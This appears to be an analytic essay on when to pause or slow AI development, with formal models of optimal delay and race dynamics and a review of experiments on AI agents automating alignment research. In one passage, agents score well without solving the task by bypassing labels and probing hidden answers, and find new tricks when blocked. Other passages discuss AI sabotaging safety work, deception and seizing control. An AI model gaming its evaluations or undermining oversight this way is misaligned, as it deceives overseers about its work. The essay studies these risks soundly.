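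In the second row, people lose the ability to oversee AI a year before any model is good enough to help. Slowing down makes slack worse because it delays the useful models by more than it lengthens the window. Going faster brings slack closer to minus one but never to zero, because the research still has to start after the window has closed. The only solutions are to stop before the dangerous level, to raise the level at which oversight fails, or to find research that can begin with weaker models.

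Soares's example fits the formula with Td at zero, because that research doesn't have to wait for a model. W is 26 years and Ts is 25, which leaves one year of slack, and each year cut from the window is a year lost. Anthropic, in effect, argues that Td is large for much of the work that matters.

*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* makes a related distinction between delaying a technology and introducing it gradually. Delay helps people already working who would continue whatever happens in AI, while gradual introduction helps people who respond to the early versions. A slowdown can help both groups, but it helps the second only if the early versions exist before the dangerous ones.

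### Why the timing of a pause matters

Suppose that in the first row of the table, governments stop capability progress for two years while researchers keep working. If the pause begins after a year and a half, useful models already exist. The window now closes after five years, and the research, which began after one year, also finishes after five. Slack has risen from minus two years to zero, an increase equal to the full length of the pause.

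If the same pause begins after six months, the window still closes after five years, but the useful models now arrive after three years, so the research finishes after seven. Slack is still minus two years, so the pause has not helped this research. In general, a pause of P years adds P to slack if it starts between the useful and the dangerous level. If it starts before the useful level, it adds P to both the window and the wait for useful models, so slack doesn't change.

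A well-timed pause also causes less delay than a steady slowdown. Halving the pace from the start brings slack to zero too, but it delays the dangerous level, and whatever benefits come with it, by three years instead of two. One of those three years is extra time spent waiting for models that can help.

In this model, the pace of progress before useful AI systems arrive doesn't affect slack, because the research can't start until then. This is the strongest argument for Clymer's approach of scaling first. It is less convincing outside the model, because some research could have used the earlier years, and a company or country that has raced to the useful level may find it hard to slow down. The model also leaves out the computing power that could build up during a pause.

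### How the effects differ between research agendas

Alignment researchers work on several problems at once, and the wait for better models is different for each.

| Agenda | Scarce input | Slowdown | Pause | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of agents | Serial thought | Helps from the start | Adds its full length at almost any time | Does harm, unless AI systems become good theorists |
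| Interpretability | Access to the inside of models, computing power, some serial thought | Helps once models are worth studying | Gives time to study one kind of model thoroughly | Makes findings go out of date sooner |
| Experiments on frontier models | Model access and feedback from use | Gives more time with each model but delays new failures | Helps once the failures have appeared | Reveals failures sooner but leaves less time to fix them |
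| Automated alignment research | Capable models that people can trust, and computing power | Delays the AI researchers at first, then gives them longer to work | Helps most if they exist and people can still control them | Brings them sooner but may leave them little time |

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, try to work out what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and remain stable while it changes itself. They need few chips and no advanced model, so they could use the extra time from a slowdown immediately. Soares favours more of this work, even though some of it might also advance capabilities, because he considers it much more serial than most alignment research. But he guesses that it won't work, and doesn't want everyone to switch to it. Engineers may be unable to use a theory of ideal agents to train the neural networks that companies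 build, in which case a decade of extra time would help little.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, somewhat as a programmer might work out how an unfamiliar program runs. Anthropic hopes this will eventually reveal whether a model behaves well or only appears to during tests. Outsiders can do only some of this work, because paying to query a model gives them its answers but not its internal workings. Anthropic argues that researchers have to develop large models themselves to do interpretability properly.

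Interpretability research also contains serial steps. A reader of *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that somebody has to find good ways of interpreting a given type of network before others can apply them widely. The same reader noted that small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits learn internal features that make no sense to people, while most features in larger networks trained on photographs are understandable. A model that is too weak can therefore be harder to interpret as well as less relevant. Current language models are well past that stage, so interpretability is one of the better candidates for research that would benefit from a slowdown today. A long pause would help even more, provided later models work in much the same way.

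Researchers experiment on frontier models to find bad behaviour and test ways of correcting it. A slowdown would give them longer with each model before the next one replaces it, but they would also wait longer to see failures that only more capable models show. They can reduce the wait by deliberately producing the problem in a smaller model. Anthropic described plans to train traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, so that researchers could study the traits in isolation. Such a model may not deceive people in the way a stronger one would, so this doesn't remove the wait entirely.

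Feedback from use matters to these experiments too. Millions of users try things that no test designer thought of, so a pause would cut off a source of information about how models fail if it also withdrew existing models from the public, but not if it only stopped the training of stronger ones. Access to research findings is a separate problem that more time may not solve. Tan (2026) suspects, but doesn't claim to have seen, that the leading companies have alignment findings they can't publish because the findings reveal too much about how they train their models. If he is right, outside researchers could spend a slowdown rediscovering what the companies already know, and a rule requiring companies to share such findings might help them as much as an extra year.

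Better models would help automated alignment research more than any other kind. If AI systems can do the work, thousands of copies can divide up the parallel part, and a system that thinks faster than a person might also finish serial steps sooner. In the formula, Ts would shrink once the right models arrive. The problems in Soares's example would then no longer have to take 25 years, though AI systems that are good at running experiments may be much worse at inventing concepts. Researchers have begun to test how much of this work AI can do.

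Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. In the formula, it falls between Td and W. Carlsmith isn't sure that people will benefit from the sweet spot, especially for long. He worries, among other things, that people may be unable to evaluate the AI systems' research, and that the systems may sabotage safety work while doing other tasks properly. If that happened, the systems could produce a great deal of research during a pause without bringing alignment closer to a solution.

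### The argument for a late pause

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that a pause would be "much more impactful later on", when AI systems might be able to hack the computers they run on and disable the safeguards around them. Time to work on the problem would make a huge difference then, and clear evidence of such abilities would make governments and companies more willing to act. He thinks an early pause risks using up the political will for a later one, especially if the early pause is voluntary.

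Some campaigners for a pause reject the idea of saving it for later. They think political support grows as it is used, and that people will demand a pause after an alarming incident only if they already know the idea. This view and the case for waiting are both plausible, and each can be true of different measures. Arguing for a pause now and preparing the means to enforce one could build support, but a costly pause that produced no visible progress could destroy it.

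Recognising the right moment is the harder problem. A reader of Soares's note thought the crucial period runs from when people understand roughly how AGI will work to when systems become strongly superhuman. He guessed each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of humanity's future. Another reader expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what was in it, which would make the period negative. If so, developers who wait for that understanding before they pause will pause too late.

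Nobody knows exactly at what capability levels models become useful or dangerous, and both levels vary by kind of research. Today's models are probably good enough for much interpretability work but may not be good enough to do reliable alignment research on their own. A pause now would therefore help interpretability but could delay automated alignment research. The case for a pause now would be stronger if the dangerous level might be very close, since a pause that begins after models reach that level comes too late for every agenda.

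The formula suggests that slowing progress would do less damage than stopping it if governments act too early. Suppose again that useful models are a year away, and that governments act six months too soon. If they stop progress completely, the useful models don't arrive until the pause is over. If they halve the pace instead, the models arrive six months late, but the research still gets its full four years before the window closes, so no slack is lost. As long as people are unsure whether the useful models have arrived, a strong slowdown is safer than a complete stop, unless they have good reason to think that the next step could be the dangerous one.

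## Formal models of how long to delay

In the slack formula, researchers either finish alignment in time or don't. In practice, people may have to decide when a system is safe enough to launch while some risk remains. Several economists and philosophers have modeled this trade-off. They reach conclusions ranging from stopping AI immediately to speeding it up, mostly because they disagree about what people would lose and gain by waiting.

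### A small model of the best delay

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would cause a catastrophe with probability p0, and that safety research lowers this risk at a steady rate r. After a delay of t years, the risk at launch is:

p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt)

Meanwhile, other catastrophes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic strike at a rate of h a year. If a successful launch would put an end to those dangers, humanity survives with probability:

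S(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − p(t))

Each year of waiting makes a safe launch more likely but gives other catastrophes another year to happen. Survival is highest when these effects balance, which happens when r·p = h·(1 − p). Delay therefore pays until the AI risk has fallen to:

p = h / (r + h)

If p0 is 30%, r is 0.2 (which cuts the risk by about 18% a year) and h is 0.2% a year, the best delay is about 17 years, and the launch goes ahead at a risk of about 1%. If h is 2% a year instead, the best delay is about six years, and the launch goes ahead at a risk of 9%.

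| Yearly rate of other catastrophes | Best delay if r = 0.02 | Best delay if r = 0.2 | Best delay if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60 years | 17 years | 5 years |
| 2% | none | 6 years | 2.7 years |

The best delay is shorter if safety research is fast, because the work is soon done. It can also be zero if research is very slow, because waiting adds more risk of other catastrophes than it removes from AI.

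The exact length of the delay matters less than it might seem from these numbers. In the 17-year example, humanity's chance of survival is 70% with an immediate launch, 88% after five years, 94% after ten, nearly 96% after 17 and 94% again after thirty. Most of the benefit comes in the first decade, but only if the research works. If the research achieves nothing, waiting 17 years lowers the chance of survival from 70% to 68%.

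Damon Binder published a model with the same kind of trade-off in 2021, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI risk is high compared with all other existential risks combined. With a 30% AI risk and h at 0.2%, no delay is worthwhile if r, the rate of safety progress, is below about 0.005. McAleese also notes that a war or a compute overhang could raise the AI risk, in which case p would not fall steadily.

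### Counting the lives of people now alive

Bostrom's model measures how many more years people alive today would live. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a yearly death rate m0 of 2.5%. A successful launch cuts the death rate to m1, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. The limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

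When people can also choose to wait, the best delay in Bostrom's model is:

t = (1/r) · ln( p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) )

With the same 30% risk and r of 0.2, that is about five years, and the risk at launch is about 11%. The formula is almost the same as the small model's, with ordinary deaths in place of other catastrophes. So even if two people agree on every fact about AI, one who counts deaths from old age as a harm of delay and leaves out future generations, as Bostrom deliberately does, would wait five years, while one who cares only about whether humanity survives would wait 17.

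The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best delay varies with the starting risk and the speed of safety research:

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

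Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people value. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people care 3% less about each successive year, because centuries of extra life are then worth less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best delay is 8.4 years, and people would still launch at a risk of about 21%.

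The death rate makes a bigger difference. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years if people expected medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. Old and sick people have more reason than others to want an early launch.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That description doesn't account for the model's result that delays of ten years or more are best when the risk is high. However, the model leaves out future generations, who are the main reason many people would accept a long delay, and Bostrom himself says that his results don't justify any particular policy.

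### When a pause should fall

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between its invention and its launch. He expects safety research to go much faster in the early part of that pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their research.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then research cuts the risk by 5% a year. Once AGI exists, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for another year. The rate then falls to 5% a year for five years and 2% after that. The 1.3 years of fast research after AGI remove nearly half of the remaining risk, while the five years before it remove less than a quarter. The best pause is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%.

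If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best choice in this scenario at a starting risk of 20% or 50% would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. At 80%, it would be best not to speed up. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which resembles the case for saving a pause until models are useful for alignment research.

These pause lengths come mostly from his assumptions. Many of his scenarios give 1.3 years because fast research ends at exactly that point. If he had made the fast period three years long, the best pause would probably have been closer to three years. Nobody has observed research on an AGI, so there is no evidence for either number.

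The model also places all the danger at launch, so people can build AGI and study it for years without any risk from the system itself. This is a serious weakness for Plan A, because a system might already be too capable for people to oversee before anyone launches it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows for danger during the pause. If a lab faces a monthly risk w when the pause begins, and its safety knowledge grows at a rate m a month, a pause of d months adds the following to its cumulative risk:

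w · (1 − e^(−md)) / m

If the monthly risk w starts at 0.1% and research reduces it by about 10% a month (m = 0.1), a year's pause adds about 0.7 percentage points of risk. If the new knowledge cuts all later risk in the same proportion, it removes about 70% of that risk, so a later risk of 10% falls to about 3% and the pause is clearly worthwhile. If research achieves nothing, the pause adds 1.2 points without any benefit, which is a good argument against holding AI at a dangerous level merely in the hope that someone will find a solution.

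Bostrom also considers a pause with no fixed end date, in which people don't know how risky the system is and run a new test each time research cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety. In the scenario with AGI five years away, using the tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, the tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk. With tests like these, a rule such as "pause until the system passes" would be better than any fixed number of years, provided that people follow the results and the system can't cheat.

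### Weighing economic growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Using it for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. Society should keep using the AI until:

v(c) = g / δ

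Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the United States, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, Americans should therefore accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7%.

This explains why small changes in the risk have large effects in his results. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, society should stop immediately. At 1%, the answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists instead assume that welfare has an upper limit. Under one standard version of that assumption, society should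 stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones finds that if AI also helps people live longer, large risks can be worth taking even when extra wealth is worth little, because longer lives and the risk of death are measured in the same units. Bostrom's model supports taking large risks for a similar reason, so someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend lives should reject much of the case for speed in both models.

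In Jones's simple model, AI never becomes safer, so there is no reason to pause and resume later. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's model to cover safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, and in the new version a pause was the better choice in some cases.

### Risks that recur every year and risks met once

A *state risk* lasts as long as the technology behind it. Nuclear weapons, for example, could destroy a civilisation in any year that it has them. A *transition risk* comes from introducing a new technology and disappears once the technology is safely in place, as with the launch of superintelligence in the small model.

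Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, explain, acceleration reduces the time a society spends at each level of technology. The simplest version of the argument fits in one formula. If technology level A carries a yearly risk δ(A) and a society passes through the levels at speed k, its cumulative risk is:

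H = (1/k) · ∫ δ(A) dA

Doubling the speed halves H. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology lasts 100 years and carries a risk of 0.5% a year. A society has a 61% chance of surviving it at normal speed and 78% at double speed. If the society must also get through one transition that carries a 10% risk at either speed, going faster still helps. It stops helping if going faster raises the transition risk to more than about 30%.

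Trammell and Aschenbrenner also favour growth because people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, much as the value of a year of life rises with consumption in Jones's model. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in economics. The latest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), criticises models in which stopping technological progress is perfectly safe. It finds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

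This is weaker evidence against slowing AI than it first appears. The 2024 version concerns acceleration across all sectors, whereas an AI treaty would slow one technology and could leave vaccines and other protective research alone. That version also makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration directly adds to the risk. If faster AI progress leaves too little time for alignment, as Plan A's supporters fear, the second exception could well apply.

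Aschenbrenner's earlier solo work drew further objections. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argued that it tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. A reader in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. An argument about safely reaching a richer century is little help in deciding what to do in the next five years. Aschenbrenner himself warned that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable under some conditions.

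The models reach different conclusions about speed largely because they differ on where the danger comes from. In Jones's model, the risk comes from using AI, so a society that stops using it is safe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, the world is already dangerous, so a society that stops advancing remains at risk. In the small model, whether to speed up depends on which danger is larger. Bringing superintelligence forward by ten years avoids about two percentage points of other risk if h is 0.2% a year, but about 18 points if h is 2%. It increases total risk if the lost research time raises the AI risk by more than that.

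### How competition cuts safety

All these models assume that somebody can choose the pace for everyone. One commenter on the same early work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar problem among teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

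Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams also have a degree of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

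Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it gains a better chance of winning, but it also accepts more danger if it would have won anyway. When neither cutting nor adding precautions would help any team, all of them choose:

s = μ / (e·n)

or complete safety if that number is above one. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger entirely in this case, and among five teams it reduces the chance of disaster to 60%.

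More information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% if they know everyone's. This complicates a slowdown agreement, which requires countries to check what their rivals are doing. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that teams could agree to take more precautions than competition would otherwise allow. A treaty that limits what the teams do with the information might therefore be safer than secrecy.

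If every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of one. With a lead of 0.4, the safety level is 0.4 if enmity is 1 and 0.8 if enmity is 0.5. This is a simple reason why a company might use its lead for safety work, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, and why it would have little room to do so if its rivals were close behind.

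The race model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to work out how long a delay should last. It does suggest that extra time may be wasted if teams spend it racing. In the small model, r could fall almost to zero if each developer used the extra time to catch up with the others instead of making its systems safer.

### What makes AI safer while people wait

In the small model and Bostrom's basic model, AI becomes safer with calendar time. This assumption fits research that mostly needs years of thought. In the race model, safety depends on how much developers are willing to give up for it, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it depends partly on how much society is willing to spend. If safety is limited mainly by money and effort, a rule that makes every developer spend more on it could do as much as a delay. A slowdown would still help if it moved researchers and computing power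 from capabilities to safety.

Safety may also depend on capability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, how much safety knowledge grows during a pause depends on the share of effort that goes to safety and how productive safety research is at that stage of development. If AI became safer only as it became more capable, slowing it down would bring no safety benefit and would leave more time for other catastrophes.

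Suppose, for example, that superintelligence is ten years away at the normal pace, launching it today would carry a 30% risk, and other catastrophes strike at 0.2% a year. At the normal pace, research reduces the AI risk to 4.1% by launch in every row of the table below, and humanity has a 94.0% chance of survival. At half the pace, the launch comes after twenty years.

| What lowers the AI risk | AI risk at half pace | Chance of survival at half pace |
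|---|---|---|
| Calendar time only | 0.5% | 95.6% |
| Half time, half capability | 1.5% | 94.6% |
| Capability only | 4.1% | 92.2% |

The slowdown helps in the top two rows and hurts in the bottom one. The differences are small because research in this example removes most of the danger by year ten. If research progressed more slowly, the delay could matter much more.

### The inputs nobody has measured

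The models can show which inputs matter, but they can't determine the values of those inputs. Estimates of p0, the risk of launching superintelligence now, and of h are judgements, because there are no past launches or human extinctions to count. Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", yet moving from 1% to 2% changes his model's result from using AI for 40 years to stopping immediately.

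For Plan A, the most important missing number is probably r, the rate at which research makes AI safer. METR and Epoch measure how quickly AI becomes more capable, but there is no comparable figure for r. In the first row of the small model's table, raising r from 0.02 to 0.2 shortens the best delay from 60 years to 17.

Researchers could measure part of r by repeating the test with planted faults every year on one unchanged model. If the share of missed faults fell from 40% to 32% in a year, r would be about 0.22 for that kind of failure. Some of the improvement might come from checking tools built on newer models, so researchers would have to repeat the test without those tools to measure the effect of time and thought alone.

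## Experiments on whether AI can speed up alignment research

If AI systems can do much of the alignment research, a slowdown would help less, and the best time to start it may be once such systems exist. The time they save depends on how much of the work they can take over. Suppose, in the slack model, that the research needs four years of human work, that it starts when useful models arrive after one year, and that the window closes after three. Without help from AI, the research finishes two years late. If AI systems can do three quarters of it ten times as fast as people, it takes 1.3 years and finishes about eight months early. If they can do only one quarter of it at that speed, it takes 3.1 years and finishes more than a year late, unless a slowdown lengthens the window. In the second case, AI systems that worked a hundred times as fast as people would save only about another month,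 because people would still have to do the other three quarters.

### Trials with a score to improve

In most trials so far, AI agents have tried to improve a numerical score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains a model to reduce faults such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agent did better than simpler methods that don't adapt as they go.

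In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents had to train a strong model as well as they could using labels from a weaker model, which were often wrong. A method's score is the fraction it recovers of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that got the strong model to 75% would score 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

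The human score is a weak baseline because the two researchers had far fewer hours and were adapting old methods. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but another carried over only to mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly.

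The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the coding task, for example, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. They also recovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

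People helped by giving the agents different research directions. Without that, the agents converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, called this the only meaningful role a human had played in the research, and asked when machines would be able to do it themselves. His description understates the contribution of the people who designed the problem and the score.

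### Ten known failures

A larger trial followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small, publicly available models to reduce one bad behaviour at a time.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise |
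| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
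| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again. The rules banned copying a stronger model's behaviour or using test data, and a separate AI monitor read the agents' code to enforce them.

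Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five public tests. They scored a method on each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so an improvement from 60% to 80% scores 50%. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that scores 80%, 80% and 5% on three tests gets 32% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

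Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations that another AI system ran as an audit. When agents had only one test to improve on, their fixes did not carry over. The results therefore depend on people having already built several good tests of the same failure.

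Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years of experience on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

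This comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error were typically five points, the winner would look about 13 points better than it was. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

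After the fixes, scores for following instructions also fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The samples were so small that the check would generally catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten probably isn't. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described the methods as "preserving general capability", which the current version changes to "largely preserving".

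Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from people supplying the ideas, the role Clark thought was left for humans. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But every run drew on a survey of published research, and for sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. The agents were good at developing people's existing ideas. That may be enough to fix many known failures, but it is weak evidence that agents could find the missing concepts needed to solve Soares's 25-year problems.

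### Whether a weaker model can align a stronger one

Plan A would eventually need AI systems that can help align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

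This is encouraging, but the winning data had an advantage because Sonnet 5 had been improving its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's own training also had to deal with far more than ten failures. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than two months of progress at the recent pace. The result therefore supports a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next, provided the steps in capability are small. It is much weaker evidence that people, or AI systems they trust, could align something far more capable.

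### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 agents on two research questions that had no score to improve. Each came from an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answer. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model usually receives. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

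The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But both papers failed, scoring two and one out of six. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original researchers', but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways to detect changed data, and when these failed, it argued that no such method could exist.

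AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran out of money in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same faults.

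Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The original researchers also had much more time than the AI system. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. But the graders criticized basic choices of data and reasoning, which more time would probably not have fixed. Newer models may do better, though in METR's November tests no model designed a useful new measure of AI ability.

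Chen's agents and Kirgis's main ones ran on the same model, so the difference probably comes mostly from the task. An agent with a score and half-hour experiments can succeed despite poor judgement, because it soon learns that an idea has failed and can try another. Without a score, it has to decide which results matter and when to give up on an approach. AI systems can therefore already do useful work on known, measurable failures, and a slowdown now could give them more time for it. Systems that are useful for open questions may not exist yet, and a slowdown would delay them.

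### The problem of checking the answers

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating this research safely. He proposes starting with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate conceptual research, where neither experiments nor proofs are much help. A claim about how a superintelligence would behave once nobody could stop it probably counts as conceptual, since people can't safely run the experiment. Einstein's theory of relativity does not, because physicists could test its predictions.

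A reader in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. The reader had found two measurements of how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical signals, one about ten times the other, and concluded that one experiment had measured something else. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The same problem arises when an AI system reviews research. A person can usually check a missing idea that the system points out, but has nothing to check when it reports that no ideas are missing.

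Carlsmith replied that capabilities research also has this problem, so companies will have a commercial reason to solve it. That is a good answer for alignment research that resembles biology or computer science, but he accepts that it doesn't cover the part closer to philosophy and forecasting, where human judgement has a worse record. Another reader suggested that AI systems might be able to seize control before they can do alignment research as well as the best people. In the slack model, the window would then close before the useful models arrived. Carlsmith considers this possible but not the main case.

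Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They imagine each generation of AI systems gathering evidence on whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. Somebody then has to judge how much the tests reveal about real behaviour and combine the results into one estimate of the risk.

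Combining the results is hard because the papers may share assumptions. Suppose the risk that the new system is dangerous starts at 50%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and they provide no evidence if it is. The risk is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

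Human researchers can make this error too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one model also share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone can read carefully. Some mistakes would be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested what the test checks for. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

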